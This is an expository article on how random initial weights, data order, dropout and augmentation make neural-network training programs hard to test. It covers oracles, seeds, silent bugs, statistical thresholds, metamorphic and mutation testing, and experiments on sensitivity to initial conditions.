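# Randomness in neural-network training and why it makes machine-learning systems hard to test

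## How software tests work and where randomness enters training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots all run on such networks. A training program, rather than a programmer, chooses the weights, adjusting them until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The final weights are the trained model. The training program uses random numbers, most importantly to pick the initial weights, so two runs of the same program on the same data usually produce different models. This complicates testing, because tests for most programs rely on the same input giving the same output every time.

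### Tests and oracles

To test a function that squares a number, a tester might call it with 3. The test passes if the function returns 9 and fails otherwise. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, also uses a squaring program as an example, and reduces testing to stimulating a system and observing its response.

The tester needs a way to determine that 9 is the correct result. This is called a test oracle, a term that Barr and colleagues trace to William Howden in 1978. They define it as a function that takes a sequence of stimuli and responses and returns true or false, though it may be partial, giving no verdict for some sequences. For squaring, the oracle is arithmetic. For other programs it may be a written specification, an earlier version of the same program, or a person who judges the output. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*,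 an essay by an instructor in the subject, treats oracles as decision aids that can mislead. The tester may pass a program that did something wrong (a missed fault) or fail one that behaved properly (a false alarm).

Regression testing means running the tests again after a change to the code. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Machine Learning Testing*, describe its purpose as checking that a repair solves the reported problem and introduces no new ones. Very often the oracle is the output from before the change. If the function returned 9 yesterday and returns 10 today, and nobody meant to change the result, the latest edit broke something. This inference is valid only if the output stays the same when the code is unchanged.

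Barr and colleagues count configuration, platform settings and device state as part of a test's stimulus, along with the explicit input, because they can all affect what the program does. By that definition, the random numbers in a training run are also part of the stimulus, so a tester who doesn't control them runs a slightly different test each time.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, write a network as

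$$y = f(x; W, b)$$

where $x$ is the input (the pixels of an image, say), $y$ is the output (a probability for each possible label), and $W$ and $b$ are the adjustable numbers. Strictly, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the biases, which are added constants, but "weights" will cover both here. The function is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the products, adds its bias and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, because the training data give no target values for them.

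Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, and this is the loss. For classification the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that gives ten labels equal probability has a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$; one that puts 0.9 on the correct label has a loss of about 0.11. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its gradient therefore lowers the loss, at least for a small enough step. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step many times:

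$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell_i(W_t)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $B_t$ is a small batch of $m$ training examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explained how to compute these gradients for hidden layers. They noted that changing the weights after every example departs from true gradient descent, but argued that the departure is negligible if the learning rate is small enough.

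The update rule is deterministic given the initial weights $W_0$, the losses and the sequence of batches, so randomness enters training through these inputs.

### Why the initial weights must differ

It would be convenient for testers if every run began with all weights at the same value, such as 0.5. A network with two hidden units is enough to show why this fails. Let the input be a single number $x$, let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights into the two hidden units, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the weights from them to the output:

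$$y = v_1\,\phi(w_1 x) + v_2\,\phi(w_2 x)$$

With a target $y^*$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - y^*)^2$, the gradients for unit $j$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_j} = (y - y^*)\,\phi(w_j x), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = (y - y^*)\,v_j\,\phi'(w_j x)\,x$$

If $w_1 = w_2$ and $v_1 = v_2$, the two hidden units have the same gradients. For example, suppose all four weights are 0.5, $x = 1$, the target is 1, $\phi$ is ReLU and the learning rate is 0.1. Both hidden units output 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, every gradient is −0.25, and every weight moves to 0.525. The units are still equal, so they get equal updates at every later step, and the network behaves as if it had only one hidden unit.

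If $w_2$ starts at 0.3 instead, $v_1$ is 0.53 and $v_2$ is 0.518 after one step. From the second step onward, the incoming weights also move by different amounts, so the units can specialise.

Rumelhart and colleagues described this problem in 1985 and solved it by starting from small random weights. One of their test problems was exclusive-or, where the output is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two merged hidden units cannot solve it on their own, because together they divide the four possible inputs with only one straight line, and no single line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0.

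The chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares the gradients of 16 hidden units in one layer. The largest difference between them is 0.00 when the weights are constant and 0.16 when they are random. Repeating the random-weight check in three other programming libraries gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.20, because each run draws its own random numbers. All four results are correct, so a test requiring exactly 0.16 would wrongly fail three of them. A test requiring only a value above zero would pass all four, but it would also pass many broken programs.

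The argument requires only that the weights be unequal, so a fixed table of unequal numbers would also work. An earlier version of Dive into Deep Learning also points out that dropout, a random step described below, would make the units differ even if their weights started equal. Random draws are the easy way to get millions of unequal numbers of a suitable size. In a deep network, weights that are too small make the gradients shrink toward zero from layer to layer, and weights that are too large make them grow too large. He initialization, a standard method for ReLU layers, draws each weight from a distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit. For 256 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.09. The programmer specifies the distribution but leaves the values to chance, so an unlucky draw from the right distribution is not a fault in the code,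 though a wrong variance is.

### The other sources of randomness

Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, list four common sources that belong to the training method itself. Together they make up algorithmic randomness:

- Initial weights, for the reason above.
- Data order. The program shuffles the examples before each pass through the data, which changes the batches $B_t$. Shuffling keeps the network from fitting too quickly to whichever label happens to come in a long block.
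- Dropout. During training, a dropout layer sets a random part of its input to zero, so that each unit trains on different portions of the data. This helps against overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely and does badly on new ones.
- Data augmentation. The program alters training examples at random, for example by flipping or cropping images, to get more variety out of the same data.

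All four are used on purpose because they tend to improve the trained model or speed up training. Pham and colleagues call training runs identical if they use the same data, algorithm and network, even if their random draws differ. Run-to-run variance is the spread of results across identical runs.

Hardware and libraries can also introduce unintended randomness, called implementation randomness. Even with the same random draws, two runs can differ slightly, for instance because a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers in a different order each time.

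### What a seed fixes

Computers mostly use pseudorandom numbers, which a generator computes from its internal state. A seed sets that state at the start. *The Challenge of Reproducible ML* (Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam, 2021) explains that giving the generator a specific seed should make it produce the same numbers again. If a tester fixes every seed, training repeats the same initial weights, shuffling, dropout and augmentation. These fixed-seed runs appear to make ordinary regression testing possible again.

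Setting random seeds makes training repeatable, up to a point. PyTorch, a library that many training programs use, has its own random-number generator, Python has another, and the numerical library NumPy has a third. Each needs its own seed, as do the separate processes that load data in parallel. Even then, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page last updated in October 2025, results are not guaranteed to be identical across PyTorch releases or platforms, or between an ordinary processor and a GPU.

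A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not which part of the program receives each one, and this less obvious gap may be the worse one for regression testing. If a programmer adds a harmless operation that draws one random number early in the run, every later draw shifts by one place, and the run gets different initial weights under the same seed. The extra draw may not even be visible in the code. According to PyTorch's documentation, for example, the matrix routine `torch.svd_lowrank` uses random numbers internally. A correct change to the code can therefore alter the result of a fixed-seed run, which is a problem for regression tests because they are used to check code changes.

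*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) treats a model's performance as a distribution rather than a single value. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but it picks only one point from that distribution. It doesn't show whether that point is typical or whether the code that produced it is correct.

### Testing the program and testing the model

Testing the training program is quite different from testing the trained model. Zhang and colleagues locate machine-learning bugs in the data, the learning program (their term for the training program) or the framework (a library such as PyTorch). These three together produce the model.

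The trained model is easier to test than the training program. Its weights no longer change, so the same input gives the same output, unless the model makes random choices when it answers, as chatbots usually do. The oracle is a set of labelled examples kept out of training. The test result applies only to that model, because another run of the training program gives another model with its own score.

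The training program lacks this oracle because nobody knows in advance which weights a correct program should produce. Testers can train a model and check its accuracy instead, but Ben Braiek and Khomh give two reasons to distrust this method. Every model makes some mistakes, so a wrong prediction does not prove that the program has a fault. It is also unclear what accuracy a correct program should reach on a new problem, so a decent score does not prove that the program is correct.

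Gradient descent can also hide faults, because it adjusts whatever weights the fault has left adjustable and the loss still goes down. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) gives examples of such silent bugs. In one, the code defines a layer but never calls it. In another, the programmer replaces the network's output layer after setting up the optimizer (the component that applies the update rule), so the new layer's weights never change. The program still runs, and the loss decreases somewhat. *TFCheck* (2019) uses the term "coincidental correctness" for cases where a bug is present but, by luck, causes no visible failure.

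This happens in widely used code. *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes a fault that Hugging Face repaired in October 2024 in the training code of its Transformers library. When a batch is too large for memory, a program can process it in pieces and add up the gradients before making one update, a method called gradient accumulation. The result should be the same as for the whole batch. The library instead averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those results. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens (word fragments) with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct average is 110/100, or 1.1. The faulty one is the average of 2 and 1, or 1.5, which gives the short piece far too much influence. The fault had been there for some time before it was discovered through a mismatch in losses between runs with gradient accumulation on and off,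 so the comparison of two supposedly equivalent settings served as the oracle.

Sometimes a bug has no visible effect on the loss. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the 2022 training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, on 384 GPUs. Some layers were copied in full onto several GPUs, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug capped these layers' gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating a different error. *TTrace* (2025) also reports that training programs with silent bugs can show loss and gradient curves similar to those of a correct program.

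Rivera-Landos and colleagues trained models with versions of PyTorch from just before and just after bug fixes, under controlled randomness. On a limited sample, they found no evidence that the bugs changed the models' performance. The bugs may have been harmless for those models, but either way, performance scores would not have revealed them.

Training programs can still be tested with some ordinary pass-or-fail checks. Jiang and colleagues first assumed that their checks would have to be probabilistic, then concluded that the non-determinism comes from checking at too high a level. The rule that copies of the same weights stay equal across GPUs holds on every correct run, whatever the seed. So does a rule checked by Gwardys's tool, that the optimizer must include every trainable weight. But such rules don't catch every bug. Gwardys found that a tool that checks the model before training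 could detect only 3 of 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The tool that Jiang and colleagues built checks the program during training and caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors, but it has to infer its rules from training programs that already work. Where no such rule is available, the tester has to rely on loss and accuracy, and a disappointing result from a single run could be due to a fault or to chance.

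## Theory: what pass and fail mean when the program is random

Software-testing researchers began decades ago to study programs whose correct output is unknown. Output that changes from run to run needs separate treatment, because it makes testing hard even when the tester knows the target value to three decimal places.

### Programs without an oracle

Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if checking its output would take an extraordinary amount of time. The name is a little misleading, because anyone can run such a program on as many inputs as they like, but nobody can say whether the outputs are right. This difficulty is to be expected with programs that people write to find an answer they don't have. An engineer who already knew the stresses in a new bridge, for example, would not need a program to calculate them.

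One remedy Weyuker discussed is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they may still share a mistake.

In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero measured how much substitute oracles can distort accuracy estimates. Guerriero trained a small network to read handwritten digits, hid the labels of 39,500 further images, and tested the network on 20,000 of them at a time. The network got 96% right according to the hidden labels. Using the majority answer of this network and two others as the oracle raised the estimate to 98.6%, because the vote missed some errors. Using a set of rules derived partly from the training data lowered it to 92%, because the rules marked some correct answers as wrong.

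### A known target and a random result

Better knowledge of the right answer would solve Weyuker's problem, but it would not remove randomness. For example, a program that simulates a fair die has a complete specification: each face should come up with probability 1/6. No single roll can violate that. Even a correct program will roll four sixes in a row once in every 1,296 sets of four rolls, on average, so a tester who sees this result and knows the full specification still cannot be certain that the program is wrong.

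The same thing happens with accuracy. Suppose that a correct training program produces models with a mean accuracy of 0.960 on a fixed set of labelled images, and that the standard deviation across identical runs is 0.005. Assume for now that the scores follow a normal distribution. The test trains one model and requires an accuracy above 0.950. This limit is the assertion bound. It lies two standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of a false alarm is

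$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.950 - 0.960}{0.005}\right) = \Phi(-2) \approx 0.023$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A false alarm in 2.3% of runs may sound tolerable. But if a project has 50 independent tests like this one, the probability that at least one fails is $1 - (1 - 0.0228)^{50}$, or about 68%. On most days the suite fails and nothing is wrong.

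Now suppose that a programmer introduces a fault that costs four images in every thousand, so the mean drops to 0.956. The faulty program passes with probability $\Phi(1.2)$, about 88%. Moving the bound only exchanges one error for the other:

| Assertion bound | Correct program fails | Faulty program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.940 | 0.003% | 99.9% |
| 0.950 | 2.3% | 88% |
| 0.955 | 16% | 58% |
| 0.958 | 34% | 34% |

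A programmer tired of false alarms will probably lower the bound to 0.940, which makes false alarms very rare but also makes the test useless against this fault. Some tools estimate the bound from repeated runs, which is better than guessing, but no bound can separate two distributions that overlap this much.

Rerunning a failed test and accepting a pass on the second attempt has a similar effect. False alarms drop to about one in 1,900, but the fault goes undetected 98.7% of the time.

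With the bound at 0.950, a tester who doesn't yet know whether the code is correct learns almost nothing from a pass. Suppose that one code change in 20 introduces this fault and the others are harmless. A pass then lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to about 4.5%, and only about 21% of failures come from the fault.

### Testing the average of several runs

Averaging helps, because the mean of $n$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run. The tester can then replace the fixed bound with a test of the null hypothesis that the old and new versions of the program have the same mean accuracy. The tester trains each version $n$ times with different seeds and takes the difference $D$ between their average accuracies. Under the null hypothesis, $D$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

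For a two-sided error of 5%, the test fails when $D$ is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations away from zero. The tester also wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size $\delta$. For that, $\delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the limit, because a normal variable stays above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Therefore

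$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.004$, this gives 24.5, so the tester needs 25 runs of each version. The calculation treats $\sigma$ as known. If the tester estimates it from the same runs and uses a t-test, which allows for the extra uncertainty, each version needs 26 runs. Testing only for a drop takes about 20 runs of each version.

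If the versions had equal means, at most 5% of comparisons would show a difference large enough to fail. A pass doesn't show that the versions are equal, since a drop of 0.002 would still pass about 71% of the time with 25 runs each.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the drop gets smaller, because the formula divides by $\delta^2$. Detecting a drop of 0.001 takes 393 runs per version. Running many tests at once also increases the number of runs needed. Fifty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time, which is worse than the original suite. To keep the rate for the whole suite near 5%, each test needs a rate of 0.1%, which raises the number of runs from 25 to 54.

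### Rare failures

Some faults leave most runs untouched and ruin a few. The loss may blow up, for example, or the network may get stuck and give every image the same label. The quantity of interest is then the probability $p$ that a run fails. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, the tester needs enough clean runs to make this probability at most 5% when $p$ is 1%:

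$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So the tester needs 299 runs without a failure. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473. After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. The 25 runs that were enough to detect a small drop in the mean give a bound of only about 11%, even if all of them succeed.

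### What breaks when the assumptions fail

The 2.3% figure assumes a normal distribution, and without that assumption the mean and standard deviation give a much weaker guarantee. By Cantelli's inequality, a distribution of any shape can have at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of its probability $k$ or more standard deviations below the mean. That permits false alarms in up to 20% of runs with the bound at 0.950, and in up to 5.9% with the bound at 0.940, compared with 0.003% for a normal distribution. Actual false-alarm rates may well be far below these limits, but checking the tail of a distribution takes many runs.

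An occasional collapse also makes the t-test unreliable. Suppose that 24 of the new version's 25 runs behave normally and one ends with an accuracy of 0.10. The average drops by about 0.034, more than eight times the drop that the test was built to detect. But that run also raises the standard deviation to about 0.17, so the t-statistic is about 1, well short of significance, and the test passes. A rank-based comparison, which uses only the order of the scores, keeps its power to detect ordinary drops despite the collapsed run. However, one collapse in 25 runs barely changes its result, so the tester has to count failures to catch that kind of fault.

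Independence matters in both calculations. If all 50 tests in the suite check the same trained model against the same bound, they pass or fail together, and the suite raises a false alarm 2.3% of the time instead of 68%. It also gives one piece of evidence instead of 50. For averages, if any two runs of a version have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

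With a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ between runs, 25 runs give about as much information as seven independent ones. Such a correlation could arise if the runs of one version share a random choice, such as the data order, that the other version doesn't share. If they share every seed, they are nearly one run repeated 25 times.

The finite test set adds sampling noise. If a model's true accuracy is 0.96, its score on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.002 from the choice of images alone. Further training runs don't reduce this noise, because every model is scored on the same images. Much of it cancels when the tester compares two versions on the same images, but it still affects any estimate of accuracy on new images.

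### Metamorphic testing

The tests described so far compare a program with a target or an older version, but a new program may have neither. In that case the tester can use metamorphic testing, which means changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and checking for that effect. *Statistical Metamorphic Testing of Neural Network Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2021) gives the example of a program that calculates the standard deviation of a list. Shuffling the list should not change the result, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct value. Passing is only weak evidence that the program is correct, because a program that returns 7 for every list would also pass.

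If the program is random, both outputs vary, and the relation has to hold between their distributions. For some changes to the data, the relation follows from symmetry. Suppose the tester mirrors every image in the training and test sets. Each set of initial weights has a mirrored version that leads to the same predictions on the mirrored images, and the usual random initialization is equally likely to draw either. One run on the original images and one on the mirrored images may disagree, but the distribution of predictions should be the same, provided that the layers and any augmentation treat left and right alike. Blurring the images, by contrast, removes some information, so a correct program's distribution of predictions could reasonably change.

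Rehman and Izurieta applied the statistical form to two networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (PeerJ Computer Science, 2025). Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to look for patterns. One had 27 layers and the other 12, and both were trained on 5,216 images and tested on 624. The study used seven relations: blurring the images, flipping them along either axis, rotating them by 180 degrees, sharpening them, adding a small rectangle near the border, and scattering dots across them. If the tester applies any one of these changes to all the training, validation and test images, a correct program's predictions should not change significantly.

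For each relation, Rehman and Izurieta trained 30 models on the original images and 30 on the altered ones, without fixing the seeds. They compared the two groups' answers for each test image. The simplest comparison was a vote, which registers a violation if the most common label changes. Chi-square and Fisher's exact tests compared how often each label occurred. A t-test and a permutation test, which shuffles results between the two groups to see what differences chance produces, compared the predicted probabilities. Probabilities contain more information than labels. In one of their examples, six models assign one class probabilities of 0.71 to 0.79 before the change and 0.51 to 0.57 after it. The vote registers no violation because the label stays the same, even though the shift in probability is large.

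To measure how well this worked, they planted 103 faults in the code. Most were invalid or crashed the program, and a few did not change its behaviour, which left fourteen, seven per network. Every statistical method caught six of the seven faults in each network when it used all seven relations together. Single relations did worse, especially with labels. On the larger network, the vote caught zero to four of the seven faults, depending on the relation, while the t-test caught five or six.

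The surviving fault made every trained model give the same class and the same probability for every image. The answers were wrong but perfectly consistent, so no relation could expose them. A simple check that the output depends on the input would have caught this fault, just as it would catch the program that always returns 7.

The detection rate of six out of seven is uncertain because the sample is small. If the faults were a random selection, the 95% interval would run from 42% to nearly 100%. The rate also doesn't measure how often the method would reject correct code. With 624 images and a 5% chance of error on each, a single relation should produce about 31 significant differences by chance, so treating any one of them as a violation would fail almost every correct program. Rehman and Izurieta checked that the seven changes had no significant effect on the overall accuracy of the original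 networks, but overall accuracy is a coarser measure than the predictions for single images. The method also requires at least 240 trainings for every version of the code, with 30 models for each of the seven relations and 30 for the original images.

### Mutation testing: deciding whether a planted fault was caught

Testers call a program with a planted fault a mutant, and they use mutants to grade a set of tests. A test that detects a mutant kills it, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. In ordinary software, a test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's on a single input. This rule doesn't work for neural networks, because two training runs of the same original program produce networks that disagree on some inputs, so the rule would detect a fault where none was planted.

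Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, therefore compared distributions, following an earlier proposal by two of them. Their tool trains the original and the mutated program 20 times each and counts the mutant as killed if the accuracies differ with a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5. The effect size is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. The fault in the accuracy example has an effect size of 0.8, and 20 runs per version would detect it only about 70% of the time. The effect-size condition, which should screen out trivial differences, adds little here because an ordinary t-test on two groups of 20 isn't significant unless the observed effect size is at least about 0.64.

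The tool's 24 kinds of mutation, such as wrong labels, missing training data and an unsuitable loss function, are based on three studies of real faults. Trying them on five systems took 13,400 training runs. Before comparing test sets, Humbatova and colleagues dropped the mutations for which statistical power was below 80%. This removed eight kinds of mutation for a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. On that network, the remaining mutants distinguished well between a strong test set and a weak one. The full test set scored 1.00, and a set reduced to the images that the network classified with complete confidence scored 0.12.

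Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether another tester who repeated the 20 trainings would reach the same verdict. They trained 200 correct models of the MNIST network, and 200 more for each of five mutants that deleted part of the training data. They then drew groups of 20 from these pools thousands of times and applied DeepCrime's rule to each pair of groups:

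| Training data deleted | Probability that the rule reports a mutant |
|---|---|
| None (correct code) | 0.06 |
| 3.12% | 0.13 |
| 9.29% | 0.45 |
| 12.38% | 0.47 |
| 18.57% | 0.85 |
| 30.93% | 1.00 |

Tambon and colleagues compare this to a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. The first row is less worrying than they suggest, since a test with a 5% error rate should report a difference between two groups of correct models about one time in 20. The real problem is in the middle rows, where the two verdicts are almost equally likely for a deletion of 9% or 12%.

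They propose reporting the probability of a kill, $\pi$, instead of a single verdict. They start with a uniform prior, under which every value of $\pi$ is equally plausible. If $k$ out of $N$ comparisons kill the mutant, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+k,\,1+N-k)$. They use 100 comparisons, repeat the procedure on 100 random resamples of the pool, and average the results to reduce the effect of which models happened to be in the pool. A mutant counts as likely killed if the averaged distribution is much closer to the ideal "always killed" case than to the "never killed" case. With a strict threshold, only the 30.93% deletion qualifies. The models published with DeepCrime had led to a kill for the 9.29% deletion but not for the larger 12.38% one. The new method resolves this inconsistency by giving the two nearly the same kill probability.

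This stability requires 200 trainings per version, ten times as many as DeepCrime uses. The probability also depends on the group size. With groups of 40 instead of 20, the values in the middle rows of the table would move towards 1. So $\pi$ describes the reliability of a 20-run test more than the seriousness of the fault. These can differ greatly. For example, the correct MNIST models had a mean accuracy of 99.15% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, so an effect size of 0.5 is a difference of about three images in 10,000.

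Later work has tried to reduce the computation required. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite a case in which DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for one small MNIST network. They select mutations that are hard to kill and are exposed by similar inputs to those that expose real faults, which reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6%. For each input, they estimate the probability that the original model answers correctly while the mutant answers wrongly. This probability needs to be compared with a baseline, because two runs of the same correct code can also differ in this way. If correct code classifies an image correctly in half of its training runs, then for two independent runs there is a one-in-four chance that the first is right and the second is wrong.

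*MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by weakening some of the weights in trained models. This generates mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime, but repetition is still necessary. When Kim and colleagues applied an older tool's mutation twice to the same MNIST model, the two mutants differed by 44 percentage points in accuracy. MuFF therefore starts from 20 trained models and keeps adding mutants until the standard error of the mean score is below 5% of that mean. The faster method is less realistic, because changing a trained model's weights doesn't imitate a programmer's mistake in the training code.

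DeepCrime's rule can also penalise a larger test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, found mutants that were killed by 800 test images but survived when the set grew to 900. The original and the mutant did equally well or equally badly on the extra images, which diluted the difference in accuracy. They propose testing each image separately. If 17 of 20 original models and 11 of 20 mutated models classify an image correctly, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.082, which isn't significant. With 18 against 11, the p-value is 0.031, and the image kills the mutant. One such image is enough, so a killed mutant stays killed when more images are added.

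Adding images can also kill a correct program. If 100 difficult images each had an independent 2% chance of a spurious result, 87% of comparisons between a program and itself would include at least one. Kim and colleagues also allow testers to require a minimum number of killing images, which would help, but they left the empirical evaluation to future work. To choose that minimum sensibly, a tester would first have to train the correct program many times and compare it with itself.

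## Controlled experiments: changing only the initial weights

Training a correct program many times shows how much its results vary but usually not why, because each new seed changes the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice at once. Some researchers have therefore changed only the initial weights between runs. If the trained models still differ, the initial weights must be the cause.

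### A network with nine adjustable numbers

In *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack (1990) trained a network on exclusive-or using backpropagation, Rumelhart and colleagues' method of computing gradients. The network had two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with six weights and three biases. They counted a run as successful if the output was on the correct side of 0.5 for all four training examples within a set number of epochs (passes through the examples).

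In the first experiment, the initial weights were drawn at random from ranges of different widths, and each run was allowed up to 50,000 epochs. Few runs failed when the weights lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With limits between ±2 and ±4, the failure rate varied from 5% to 50%. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that in larger networks, the rule for drawing the initial weights matters more than the exact values drawn.

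The exact initial values can matter too, as Kolen and Pollack showed in an experiment with no randomness. They fixed seven of the network's nine initial weights and varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1. This gave a 200 by 200 grid of starting points, and they trained the network from each of the 40,000 points for up to 200 epochs. They then mapped the grid, shading each point by how quickly its run succeeded. In the complicated regions of the map, a small change in one weight could turn a quick success into a failure.

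Kolen and Pollack also trained the network on inclusive-or, an easier function, and sorted the resulting networks by the signs of their nine weights and biases. Of the 512 possible sign patterns, 37 appeared. They enlarged one region repeatedly, reducing the step between starting points from 0.2 to 0.000016, and still found neighbouring points that led to different patterns. The boundaries between the patterns looked like fractals, shapes that show new detail at every magnification. Some regions looked smooth on the map of training times but not on the map of solutions, so two runs can learn equally fast and still end with quite different weights.

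Kolen and Pollack's explanation is that the problem has many solutions. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, gives a network with different weights that computes the same function. With ten hidden units, there are 3,628,800 such orderings. Each solution has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. Because gradient descent is nonlinear and moves in steps of finite size, the basins can have very complicated boundaries. Kolen and Pollack compare training to a particle moving among several heavy bodies, which may follow a complicated path before landing on one.

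The 37 patterns probably overstate the variety of solutions, since swapping hidden units can change the sign pattern without changing the function. Kolen and Pollack used the signs only as an approximation. They also made their exclusive-or maps with learning rates of about 3, far above the roughly 0.1 common for image classifiers today.

### Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found the same sensitivity in a more realistic network. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then repeated the training with the same data order, the same augmentation and deterministic GPU routines, but changed one weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

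The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, at 500 epochs, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points, and both networks were near 90% accuracy.

Summers and Dinneen repeated this 100 times, changing a randomly chosen weight each time, and compared the results with 100 runs that each started from completely new weights. They did the same for other networks. The table gives the standard deviation (SD) of accuracy in percentage points and the percentage of test images on which two models from the same group disagree.

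| Network and data | Accuracy SD, new weights | Accuracy SD, one bit changed | Disagreement, new weights | Disagreement, one bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.54% | 0.30% |

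For the 14-layer network, changing one bit of the initial weights had almost the same effect as replacing them all. A one-bit change had a weaker effect on MNIST and in a network with a single convolutional hidden layer. In that network, disagreement was 6.4% after a one-bit change and 12.5% with new weights.

The linear model fits Kolen and Pollack's explanation. It has no hidden units to swap, and its loss is shaped like a single bowl, so training leads to the same lowest loss from any initial weights. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

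Two runs with the same seed give the same model if they are identical down to the last bit. But if a GPU adds a few numbers in a different order in one run, the resulting models may differ about as much as models trained with different seeds, so making the runs nearly identical helps the tester very little.

Summers and Dinneen tried to make training more stable, but nothing they tried reduced the variability. They varied the length of training from 50 to 2,000 epochs and the maximum learning rate from 0.10 to 0.40, switched optimizers, and limited the size of the gradients.

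### The spawn-and-perturb procedure

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when in training a small change matters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose initial weights $\theta_0$, either random or from a network that has already been trained on something else.
2. Train the network up to step $t$.
3. Make a copy and add a perturbation $\sigma\varepsilon$ to its weights, where $\sigma$ sets the size and $\varepsilon$ the direction.
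4. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic computation.
5. Measure how different the two trained networks are.

With no perturbation, the two networks were identical, which confirms that nothing else varied. A $\sigma$ of 0.01 means a perturbation about 1% as large as the initial weights. Kwok and colleagues set the direction of the perturbation using either the gradient of an extra batch, which imitates an ordinary training step, or random noise.

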